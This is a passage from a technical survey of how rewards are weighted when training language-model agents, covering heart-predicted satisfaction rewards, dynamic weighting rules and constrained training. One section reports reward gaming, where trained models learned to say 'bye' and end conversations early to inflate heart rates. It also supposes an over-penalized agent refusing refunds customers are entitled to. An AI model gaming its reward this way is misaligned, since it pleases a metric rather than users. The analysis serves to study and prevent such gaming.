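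These weights also appear to set how much each task counts in training, rather than how much helpfulness a heart is worth, as they would in a plain weighted sum. The trainer kept the objectives as separate tasks. Each reward model had its own prompts, and for each prompt the trainer sampled four responses and used the selected one to update the model. The scores fit this reading. In a plain weighted sum, the version with the largest weight on hearts would have given up $0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.175$ of helpfulness for $0.3 \times 0.0072 \approx 0.002$ of predicted hearts.

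If the weights are shares of training, raising the heart weight to 0.3 cuts helpfulness from 70% to 54% of training. Some of the lost helpfulness may then come from less training on it rather than from a conflict between helpfulness and hearts. Han and colleagues found the two positively correlated and attribute the trade-off to a limited optimization budget. A fourth version, with the heart weight at 0.3 and as much training on the other tasks as before, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

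### The rise of "bye"

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both trained models learned to say "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one sample, the model with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. With the largest weight, the model could say goodbye turn after turn when users typed gibberish. Han and colleagues list visible reward gaming only for the largest weight, because the smaller one did not produce such repetition. But they remark that some responses at the smaller weight already felt like gaming, and more than 60% of the rise in "bye" had happened at that weight.

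The word "bye" itself explains little of the 28% gain in hearts. If messages with "bye" get twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the overall rate. A general habit of closing conversations could explain more, because users tend to give a heart at the end and the experiment counted hearts per message. One heart in a ten-message conversation is a rate of 10%, but in a five-message conversation it is 20%. A model that ends conversations sooner can therefore raise the rate without pleasing users more. Counting hearts per conversation would help rule this out.

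The support agent's equivalent would be closing a ticket warmly before checking that the repair worked. Han and colleagues suggest a conditioned reward, giving the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. A helpfulness model should penalize a goodbye only when it comes before the conversation has reached its end. They did not test the conditioned reward and relied on sweeping the weight instead.

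### How firm the live results are

The experiment used many prompts but collected few hearts. With a million prompts per version, the baseline's rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts, compared with about 1,097 for the smaller weight and 1,280 for the larger. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals amount to a gain of 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller weight (p = 0.034) and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger.

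The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the experiment assigned whole users to versions. Someone who likes giving hearts gives several, and all of them land in the same group. If each user sends $m$ prompts and the outcomes of one user's prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the true variance is larger than the calculated one by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For the weight of 0.1, the p-value rises above 0.05 if the variance is just 1.17 times the calculated one. With ten prompts per user, a within-user correlation of only 0.02 would cause that. The result also misses the threshold of 0.025 set by a standard correction for testing two versions against the same baseline. The 28% gain from the weight of 0.3 is much safer, since the variance would have to be about nine times the calculated one before the gain lost significance. The test therefore gives good evidence that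 a weight of 0.3 raised reactions, but only weak evidence for 0.1, the setting that Han and colleagues consider the better balance.

It is also unclear how much the extra hearts matter. A 28% gain on a rate of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points. If the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal and held at this scale, the gain would multiply the odds of retention by $1.08^{0.0028}$, an increase of about 0.02%. Han and colleagues warn that gaming may harm long-term engagement, and they leave training on retention or trust to future work. Thumbs ratings have the same gap between a quick reaction and lasting value, as became public with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

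### Inferring satisfaction without a rating

Since ratings are so rare, several groups have tried to infer satisfaction from what people do. Li and colleagues assume that a user starts with a budget of patience $b$ that depends on the task, and that every turn uses some of it up. If $f(s_t,a_t)$ is the negative contribution of the agent's action $a_t$ in dialogue state $s_t$, the patience left after $m$ turns is

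$$b(\text{goal}) + \sum_{t=1}^{m} f(s_t,a_t).$$

A network learns $b$ and $f$ together from dialogues whose outcome is known. In a successful dialogue, the sum must be at least zero. In a failed dialogue, it must be positive just before the last turn and negative at the last turn. For instance, if the budget is 10 and three turns use up 2, 3 and 6, the user leaves after the third turn because the sum falls from 5 to −1.

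The method estimates a penalty for each turn without needing anyone to rate it. However, doubling the budget and all the penalties satisfies the same conditions, so the data do not determine the scale. A developer could use the penalties to rank turns but would need another way to set their weight against task success. The method must also attribute every failed dialogue to lost patience, so it penalizes the agent even when a customer leaves to answer the door.

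The same action can also mean opposite things. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied AI overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. Someone who reads a linked page for more than 30 seconds may have found the overview inadequate, or good enough to want more. A fixed coefficient on reading time treats both cases alike. In their system, a language model reads the query, the overview and the pages the user opened, judges whether each action is a good sign, a bad sign or neither, and then predicts a rating from 1 to 5.

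They tested it on 1,318 searches where users had rated their satisfaction in a pop-up question. The predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, compared with about 0.41 for the best conventional models of user behavior. They therefore explain about a fifth of the variance in the ratings, which may be enough to compare two versions of a product over many users but makes a noisy reward for a single reply. Automatic measures of whether an overview was faithful to its sources had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.08 with the ratings. This result and the heart predictor's trouble with false statements both suggest that a satisfaction reward will not substitute for an accuracy reward.

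The evaluator that Wang and colleagues built could not serve directly as a reward in ordinary training, because rollouts sampled during training have no users to click on anything. A developer could use such an evaluator to label past conversations and then train a second model to predict those labels from the reply alone, but the second model would inherit the evaluator's errors.

Written comments say more than clicks and need less guesswork. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, have a language model read a user's comment with a summary of the task and give three scores from −1 to 1, for achieving the goal ($g$), for the quality of the process ($p$) and for the user's satisfaction ($u$). The reward is

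$$R = 0.45\,g + 0.30\,p + 0.25\,u.$$

The method updates the agent's stored memories and skills, but not the language model's parameters. Suppose a customer writes that the appliance works again but the support agent asked for the serial number three times. Scores of 1, −0.4 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.455, and the agent learns that the result was good but the process was not.

The three weights are fixed constants. An agent that fails completely but works efficiently and delights the user gets $-0.45+0.30+0.25 = 0.10$, so the system would store the failed attempt as mildly worth repeating. Making the goal's weight larger than the other two combined would prevent this, as would rewarding process and satisfaction only when $g$ is positive.

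### Choosing between a formula and a predictor

The choice of method often depends on the amount of data. Walker fitted four coefficients to 219 surveyed calls. Han and colleagues trained on about 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at a rate of 0.1%. A support company whose agent sends 50,000 messages a day would need more than five years to collect that many hearts. It could send surveys, which more people might answer, but it would probably do better to start with a regression on a few features.

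Regression also produces weights that people can question. For example, a support manager can object to valuing one solved ticket at 22.5 turns. By contrast, Han and colleagues needed a sentiment classifier and many sample responses to work out that their reward favoured cheerfulness, and they list this difficulty among the method's main challenges. The predictor has the advantage that it can pick up qualities nobody had named, such as warmth, but it can also pick up irrelevant features, such as the word "bye".

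A predictor brings a hidden overlap with the primary reward, because customers tend to be happier when the agent solves their problem. Imagine that the support agent's predictor in effect scores each reply as 0.6 times its task score plus 0.4 times its warmth. At a satisfaction weight of 1, the total reward is

$$\text{task} + (0.6\,\text{task} + 0.4\,\text{warmth}) = 1.6\,\text{task} + 0.4\,\text{warmth}.$$

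One unit of warmth is then worth a quarter of a unit of task success. A developer who took the weight of 1 to mean that the two count equally would overestimate the value of warmth by a factor of four.

The company can combine the two methods to set the predictor's weight from data. The regression should predict an outcome the company values, such as whether a customer buys again within six months. Suppose that in a logistic regression over several thousand customers, a solved ticket adds 0.60 to the log-odds of another purchase, and a rise of 1 in predicted satisfaction, holding success fixed, adds 0.30. The satisfaction weight is then $0.30/0.60 = 0.5$, and Reply A still beats Reply B at that weight. However, 0.30 is probably too high, because loyal customers may have friendlier conversations with the agent and buy again anyway. To correct for that, the company could give a random share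 of customers a warmer version of the agent and compare their purchases with other customers' over six months.

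## Adjusting weights during training from learning progress

The methods so far fix each weight before training starts. But an agent learns from some rewards faster than others. The support agent may learn to write short replies within a few dozen steps and still be learning to diagnose faults hundreds of steps later, so a weight that suits the start of training may not suit the rest. Several rules therefore adjust the weights during training, without setting a target level for any reward.

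### Schedules

The simplest rules look only at the step count. Chen and colleagues, whose work on visual questions came up earlier, train a model to turn an image into a list of facts and then answer from that list. Chen and colleagues penalize long lists with a strength of

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{\max}\,\min\big(1,\; t/T_{\text{warmup}}\big),$$

where $t$ is the training step. The penalty starts at zero and grows linearly until the end of a warm-up period, so the model can learn to write a usable list before it has to shorten it.

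In a second, simultaneous schedule, the weight on the rewards for answering from the list rises from 0 to 1 while the weight on the rewards for answering from the image falls from 1 to 0. The format reward belongs to the image group, so nothing rewards correct format after the warm-up.

Normalization can cancel a schedule's effect. In GDPO, which Chen and colleagues use, dividing the length reward by its standard deviation removes nearly all the effect of a small $\lambda$ when every answer in a group is correct. The second schedule keeps its effect because it multiplies the rewards after normalization.

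Under plain GRPO, a gradual weight schedule can change the advantages abruptly. Suppose the satisfaction weight rises from 0 to 1 over 400 steps (all figures for the support agent are invented). In a group of Replies A and B, the advantages stay the same for the first 300 steps, while the weight is below 0.75, and then reverse. Other prompts reverse at other steps, so the change may still look gradual on average.

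A schedule that lowers a reward's weight over time suits a reward that only helps the agent get started. An agent that needs valid tool calls to solve tickets will probably keep making them after the weight on valid calls reaches zero. It is less likely to keep using polite greetings if only an auxiliary reward reinforced them.

A designer who uses a schedule also has to guess when the agent will be ready for the length penalty. If the warm-up ends too early, the penalty starts while the agent is still learning the task.

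### Weights from agreement between gradients

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Yining Lu, Zilong Wang and colleagues base the weights on gradients instead. They published the paper in September 2025 and revised it in 2026. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for reward $i$, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. At each step, the rule computes

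$$I_i = g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}.$$

The influence $I_i$ is large when the reward's gradient is large and points in the same direction as the sum of all the gradients. The learning rate $\eta$ and the constant $\mu$ set how fast the weights change, and the division keeps the weights' sum at one.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the support agent has two parameters instead of billions. It has three rewards with equal weights, $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, and the gradients add up to (1, 1).

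| Reward | Gradient (invented) | Influence | Exponent | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.415 |
| Satisfaction | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.307 |
| Brevity | (−2, 1) | −1 | −0.1 | 0.278 |

The brevity reward's gradient is as large as the task reward's, but it points away from the task and satisfaction gradients, so brevity's weight falls. The satisfaction reward's weight also falls somewhat, because the task reward's share of the total weight grows.

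The rule comes from estimating the effect of the next update. If that update moves the parameters by $\eta\sum_k w_k g_k$, the unweighted sum of the rewards rises by about $\eta\sum_i w_i I_i$. Maximizing this increase alone would put all the weight on the reward with the largest influence, so Lu, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the previous weights, which gives the rule its exponential form.

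Small changes to the weights add up quickly. If the influences in the table stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would reach 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. To limit this drift, Lu, Wang and colleagues lower the learning rate over time and prove that the ratio between any two weights then stays bounded. But the bound is very loose. With three rewards, gradients no longer than 1 and values of $\eta/\mu$ that sum to 10, it allows a ratio of $e^{60}$.

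### The gradient rule against fixed weights

The main test trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems from the Math500 dataset. Simple programs scored each response 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The table gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints in each run that no other checkpoint dominated.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | GRPO | REINFORCE |
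|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% / 831 / 94.8% | 76.4% / 1,375 / 83.0% |
| Equal | 83.0% / 861 / 96.0% | 76.0% / 1,336 / 85.0% |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% / 842 / 95.0% | 75.5% / 1,361 / 82.5% |
| Gradient rule | 83.6% / 650 / 98.0% | 80.2% / 1,202 / 86.8% |

With GRPO, the gradient rule matched the best accuracy while producing responses about a fifth shorter. With REINFORCE, it did better on all three measures. With RLOO, it produced the shortest and clearest responses, but one set of fixed weights was more accurate, at 83.0% against the rule's 82.0%.

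During training, the conciseness weight fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. Lu, Wang and colleagues explain that the model soon learns to be concise, whereas its accuracy still needs to improve. They also found that a model trained only on accuracy and one trained only on clarity stayed similar to each other, while a model trained only on conciseness diverged from both. A rule that sets weights by how well gradients agree will therefore tend to favor accuracy and clarity.

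Oddly, the responses were shortest where conciseness ended up with the least weight. Raising its fixed weight from 0.25 to 0.375 did not shorten GRPO's responses either. Normalization may be part of the reason. With accuracy above 80%, many groups probably contain only correct, clear responses. In those groups, only the conciseness reward varies, so normalization cancels out its weight.

Fixed weights also did much better in another experiment in the same paper, which used a constant learning rate instead of the declining one in the comparison above. GRPO with weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0% clarity, practically the same as the gradient rule. REINFORCE with equal weights reached 79.8%, 872 tokens and 99.4%. The gradient rule was 0.4 points more accurate, but its responses were much longer and less clear. The REINFORCE figures at the constant rate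 are somewhat flattering, because each comes from whichever of three runs converged fastest. Even so, a good part of the gradient rule's apparent gain seems to come from training settings that suited fixed weights badly.

Further tests, some of them added in the revised version, covered algebra problems, database code and three other models. All methods used the same constant learning rate in these tests, and Lu, Wang and colleagues report that the gradient rule gave the best trade-offs overall. The rule helped less on two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses were consistently less accurate and a developer would most need help with the trade-off.

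The rule also takes more computing because it needs a separate gradient for every reward. A full run took about 24 hours on eight graphics cards, even with a shortcut that computed these gradients only for the middle layers. The paper's other method, which does not need separate gradients, took 14 hours. Under GRPO, runs with the rule did reach their best checkpoints in fewer steps, 62.6 on average compared with 71.5 for fixed weights.

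### Conditions the gradient rule depends on

The derivation assumes that the gradient of the total reward is the weighted sum of the gradients of the separate rewards. Clipping each update, as PPO does, breaks this assumption. Lu, Wang and colleagues therefore set the clipping limits to 100, high enough to turn clipping off in practice, and found that training improved. A developer whose agent needs clipping for stability could not simply do the same. GRPO breaks the assumption in another way, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on the weights.

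The tests also provide little evidence about rewards based on human judgement. One program scored clarity by looking for explicit steps marked with words such as "first" and "second". Another scored conciseness against the average length of earlier rollouts, so the standard got stricter as responses got shorter. A satisfaction predictor would be much noisier, and noise can raise a reward's weight because the influence $I_i$ includes the squared length of the reward's own gradient. Random errors in the estimated gradient make that squared length larger on average.

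### PAMA

The revised paper also compares its methods with PAMA, which He and Maghsudi proposed in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*. PAMA starts from an older idea, which is to choose non-negative weights that sum to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Moving along this gradient improves every objective unless it is zero. A zero gradient means the policy has reached a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves all objectives at once.

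Finding that combination requires comparing gradients with billions of entries. To avoid this, He and Maghsudi replace the gradients with the advantages, which are single numbers, and look for the weighted average of a response's advantages that is closest to zero. If the advantages are +0.3 on the task and +0.1 on satisfaction, that average is 0.1. If one is positive and the other negative, it is 0. PAMA also sets all negative advantages to zero beforehand. When it is applied to one rollout at a time, it therefore reinforces only rollouts that did better than expected on every reward, and by the smallest of their advantages.

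For the support agent, this would often mean no update. Reply A is above average on the task but below average on satisfaction, and Reply B is the reverse, so neither gets reinforced.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but a rule that works one rollout at a time can stop before reaching one. An invented Reply D, which scores 0.5 on the task and 0.4 on satisfaction, shows how. If the agent sends A, B and D equally often, A and B each fall below average on one reward and D falls below average on both, so all three updates are zero. Yet the agent would improve on both rewards by dropping D and sending A and B equally often.

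He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, with rewards such as positive sentiment, humor, harmlessness and response length, and report that it consistently beat a fixed weighted sum. It did very badly in the later comparison by Lu, Wang and colleagues, reaching 36% accuracy under GRPO with responses of 1,934 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. But they had to write their own version of PAMA because its code was not public. The poor result could come from the method, their version of it or a task it does not suit, so it is weak evidence that their own rules are better.

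### An outside test and a cheaper rule

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested the gradient rule independently. It reused the tool-calling task and rewards from the GDPO experiments, again with two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient rule | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
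| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

The gradient rule gained at most 0.86 points and lost 0.67 in one case. The figures average four evaluation runs, which do not capture the variation between training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. On a summarization task, the rule raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.76 out of 20. Even with only two rewards, it lengthened a GRPO training step on the 3B model from 119 seconds to 344.

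SAW, the method that He and colleagues propose, adds only about three seconds to that step. It sets each weight from the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation in the batch divided by its mean:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}.$$

SAW assumes that an agent has more left to learn from a reward that still varies a lot relative to its mean. In one run with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was only starting to improve. SAW would shift weight to the format reward at that point.

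For a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Suppose the support agent solves half its tickets and 90% of its replies are safe. The coefficients are 1 and 0.33, so safety gets 25% of the weight. If 99% of replies are safe, safety gets 9%. The weight rises again only after the agent has become less safe, which is too late for some failures.

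*DVAO* (2026) is also meant to follow the learning signal, but it gives more weight to rewards with higher variance within each group of rollouts. This can produce very different weights from SAW. If the agent earns one reward 1% of the time and another 50% of the time, SAW gives the rare reward 91% of the weight, while weights proportional to the variances would give it about 4%.

### One factor for the whole reward

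The second rule that Lu, Wang and colleagues propose keeps the weights that people have chosen. It tests the model after every training step and adds the result to a record if it extends the Pareto front of earlier checkpoints. The rule measures the extension by the hypervolume, the area or volume of all outcomes that some recorded checkpoint equals or beats. It then multiplies the whole reward in the next step by

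$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV),$$

where $\Delta HV$ is the gain in hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 if there is no gain and approaches 2 for a very large one.

Suppose one checkpoint of the support agent scores 0.80 on the task and 0.50 on satisfaction, and another scores 0.60 and 0.70. Measured from zero, they cover an area of 0.52. A new checkpoint that scores 0.75 and 0.65 raises the area to 0.5425. Although the new checkpoint is a good compromise, the gain of 0.0225 gives a factor of 0.534, barely above the minimum. The factor therefore depends heavily on the scale of the scores.

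More importantly, multiplying the whole reward leaves the relative weights unchanged, so if satisfaction had 0.6 times the weight of the task reward before, it still does. The factor changes the size of the update under REINFORCE but cancels in standard GRPO's normalization. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that the Dr. GRPO variant drops the division by the standard deviation, so the factor would remain there. The paper that scales the reward this way names verl as its training library but doesn't specify the GRPO variant in its main text or appendix.

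Across three algorithms and three sets of weights, the rule improved accuracy, length and clarity together in four of nine comparisons. In the other five, at least one measure got worse.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | GRPO, fixed | GRPO, hypervolume rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% / 701 / 96.2% | 85.0% / 619 / 97.0% |
| Equal | 83.2% / 687 / 93.5% | 82.5% / 683 / 95.5% |
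| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% / 650 / 97.0% | 84.0% / 731 / 96.7% |

If these GRPO runs used the standard normalization, the rule had almost no effect on the reward signal, and the differences in the table are mostly run-to-run variation. These differences are about as large as many of the gains reported for the gradient rule.

With REINFORCE, where the factor does have an effect, the rule improved all three measures in two of three settings. In the third, which used equal weights, it produced the highest factors on average but lowered accuracy and clarity. Lu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly aggressive updates. A developer could test that explanation by changing the learning rate, which would also show whether the hypervolume adds anything.

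### Whose preferences the weights express

Lu, Wang and colleagues intend the gradient rule for cases where nobody has stated a preference between the goals. The rule still implies a preference, because it adjusts the weights to raise the unweighted sum of the rewards, which counts one unit of each reward as equally valuable.

This makes the result depend on the choice of units. If the company records satisfaction in units half as large, every score doubles and the gradient doubles from (1, −1) to (2, −2). The gradients now sum to (2, 0), and satisfaction's influence rises from 0 to 4, equal to the task's, even though customers are no more satisfied and nobody has decided that their satisfaction matters more. Adding a second satisfaction predictor with the same gradient has a similar effect, as it does under GDPO, and raises the influence of each predictor from 0 to 2. A goal that conflicts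 with the others also loses weight, however important it is, and safety may well be such a goal.

So the weights depend partly on the developer's choice of rewards and units, and partly on which rewards the model can currently learn together easily. Neither measures what customers or the company would accept in exchange for a shorter reply. If the support managers have set a rate of 0.6 between satisfaction and task success, the gradient rule overrides it at the first training step.

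A developer can keep the preference separate by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priority weights, as He and colleagues suggest. The fixed weights then record what the company wants, but the effective rate still moves as SAW adjusts its own weights. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to the tasks on which the model does worst. A company may disagree with that preference, but it is explicit in the rule.

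Multi-Task GRPO also points out that weighting rules can be misled if they infer progress from GRPO's training signal. The signal is zero both when every rollout fails and when every rollout succeeds, so it doesn't distinguish a task the model cannot do from one it has mastered. The method therefore sets its weights from the actual rewards.

### Tuning weights for the primary reward alone

Two-level methods train the policy on the full weighted reward in an inner loop and adjust the weights in an outer loop to raise the primary reward alone. Auxiliary rewards then count only as far as they help raise the primary reward.

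Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, showed how to run both loops together. For a single weight $w$, with gradients $g_1$ for the primary reward and $g_2$ for the auxiliary reward, the inner step is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(g_1 + w\,g_2),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer step asks how the primary objective $J_1$ at the new parameters would change with a slightly larger weight. By the chain rule,

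$$\frac{\partial J_1(\theta')}{\partial w} = \alpha\; \nabla J_1(\theta')\cdot g_2.$$

The weight rises if the auxiliary gradient points the same way as the primary one, and falls if it points the other way. In the support agent example, if the task gradient is the same before and after the step, its product with satisfaction's gradient is 1 and with brevity's is −3, so the satisfaction weight would rise and the brevity weight would fall.

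Zheng and colleagues used this to learn a whole auxiliary reward, which a neural network computes from the game screen and the chosen action. The outer step strictly needs new rollouts from the updated policy, but they reused the old ones and corrected for the difference in probabilities. They trained agents on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each, and scores improved on most.

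With this method, Zheng and colleagues still had to search for an overall weight for the learned reward, and they tried six values of it with each of four values of another setting. They reported the best results from these 24 combinations, a choice that favors the new method over the baseline.

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) is closer to the problem of choosing weights. It takes an auxiliary reward $f$ that someone has already designed and learns only its weight, which can depend on the situation $s$ and the action $a$:

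$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

The outer loop adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to raise the true reward $r$. The support agent could then learn a high weight on warmth when it greets a customer and a weight near zero when it lists repair steps. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the motivation is that people can make mistakes when turning their knowledge into numbers, so applying a designed reward at full strength can do harm.

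But the approach only suits auxiliary rewards that exist to help the primary one. Suppose the company wants short replies because customers read them on their phones, but longer replies solve slightly more problems. The outer loop would push the brevity weight to zero, or below zero if the method allows negative weights. To keep replies short, the company has to include brevity in the outer goal, so it must still decide how much brevity matters.

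### Two-level tuning with language-model agents

For large models, following the effect of a weight through even one update adds another level of optimization. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating each complete training run as one trial. A small language model, the proposer, writes a formula for the reward. A separate agent trains on that reward, and the agent's success rate on held-out tasks becomes the proposer's reward. Through training with GRPO, the proposer learns from past trials which formulas work.

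For agents in text environments, the formula can combine four signals: whether the task succeeded, and the average step score in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One formula in the paper is $g_1 + g_2 g_3/2 - g_4/3$, where $g_1$ is success and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the step scores in order. This formula multiplies two of the signals, which a weighted sum cannot do.

They tested the method on the household tasks of ALFWorld and the school science tasks of ScienceWorld. Success rates are averages over four seeds.

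| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four signals | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| One formula for the whole run | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| A new formula each round | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

The method in the last row is in effect a schedule found by search, because the reward changes from round to round. It doubled success on familiar types of science tasks but hardly helped on new types. The outer loop scored each reward on tasks from the same pool as the training tasks, so the search did not favor rewards that also work on new types.

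In mathematics, the method also kept added rewards from reducing accuracy. Training on the MATH dataset with a reward for correct answers alone gave 59.1% accuracy. Adding a format reward lowered this to 56.8%, and averaging four signals lowered it to 54.9%, while the formula found by search gave 60.5%.

The search takes a lot of computing. On ALFWorld, it took 16 outer steps, and every formula in each step needed a training run of 40 epochs, or passes through the data. If the proposer generated eight formulas per step, the default group size in the experiments, the search took 128 runs and 5,120 epochs, compared with 100 epochs for training the final agent. Searching for a new formula each round takes less computing, about eight full runs on the same assumption. Cheng and colleagues also report that the trained proposer beat random search and an untrained proposer given the same amount of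 computing, so the gain does not come only from trying more rewards.

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a variant of two-level optimization to weight whole training conversations rather than rewards. Its second policy takes little extra memory because it shares the main language model and adds only small output layers.

In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model reads an agent's results in a racing game after each round of training and sets new reward weights. A human expert doing the same job for comparison did better on most measures. The expert raised the success rate from 0% to 93.6% by the fourth adjustment, but it fell to 26.0% after the fifth. A developer who tunes weights between rounds should save the agent and the weights from every round, since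 the last adjustment may not be the best.

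## Setting a limit and letting the weight follow

A company may not know how many solved tickets would make up for one unauthorized promise of a refund, but it may be sure that no more than 2% of replies should contain such a promise. The developer can train with that limit directly, using an algorithm that raises or lowers the auxiliary reward's weight until the agent meets it.

### A target for the KL penalty

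An early example concerns the KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize text. Runs with the same coefficient $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let $\beta$ vary:

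$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

Suppose the coefficient is 0.10, the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is $3/6 = 0.5$, which is clipped to 0.2. The new coefficient is $0.10 \times (1 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.102$. No single update can change $\beta$ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The style tasks used two million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, so $\beta$ has enough time to adjust if it changes once per batch.

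The controller also lowers $\beta$ when the divergence is below the target, so the policy diverges further whether or not that does any good. Someone still has to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues found that a larger divergence brought higher reward but less natural text.

Later projects often went back to a fixed coefficient. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), found that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results and that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. In a small-model test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under adaptive control began to drop midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the original that the KL term dominated the reward.

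### Limits on average cost

Constrained training applies the same idea to any auxiliary goal. The developer defines a cost, such as 1 for a reply that promises an unauthorized refund and 0 for any other, and solves

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the average primary reward, $J_C$ the average cost and $d$ the limit. The usual method trains the policy on $r - \lambda c$, the primary reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and after each policy update changes the multiplier $\lambda$ by

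$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the cost measured on the latest rollouts and $\eta$ sets the speed. Suppose the limit is 0.02, the measured rate is 0.05, $\eta$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.50 (all figures for the support agent are invented). The new multiplier is $0.50 + 2 \times 0.03 = 0.56$, so each unauthorized promise now costs the agent 0.56 points of task reward. Once the rate drops below 2%, the multiplier falls, and it reaches zero if the agent stays under the limit without any penalty.

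The multiplier $\lambda$ is an ordinary weight on the cost. If it settles at 0.56, training in effect subtracts 0.56 points of task score for each unauthorized promise. Support managers who think such a promise is worse than an unsolved ticket can conclude that the limit is too loose.

A developer can also set a floor, such as an average satisfaction of at least 0.70. Here $\lambda$ is the satisfaction weight, which rises when satisfaction is below the floor and falls when it is above. With only Replies A, B and C available and no KL penalty, the weight would not settle, because the best policy switches from always sending A, which falls short of the floor, to always sending B, which exceeds it, at a weight of 0.75. Each version of the agent would either miss the floor or give up more task performance than the floor requires. With the KL penalty from the earlier example ($\beta = 0.1$, all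 three replies equally likely at the start), the policy changes gradually and the weight can settle at 0.75. The agent then sends A and B 36.5% of the time each and C 27% of the time, which gives an average satisfaction of exactly 0.70.

### Lag, oscillation and damping

The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it responds late. Suppose the rate of unauthorized promises falls steadily from 5% to 2% over ten updates. The multiplier rises with every update, from 0.50 to 0.83, and peaks just as the agent reaches the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the agent may start refusing refunds that customers are entitled to. The multiplier falls only while the rate is below 2%, and by the time it is low enough, the rate may already be climbing past the limit again.

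Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed these cycles, or slow recovery from an overshoot, in most of their environments, where simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They recognized the update as integral control, which responds to accumulated error, and added the two other terms of a standard engineering controller:

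$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

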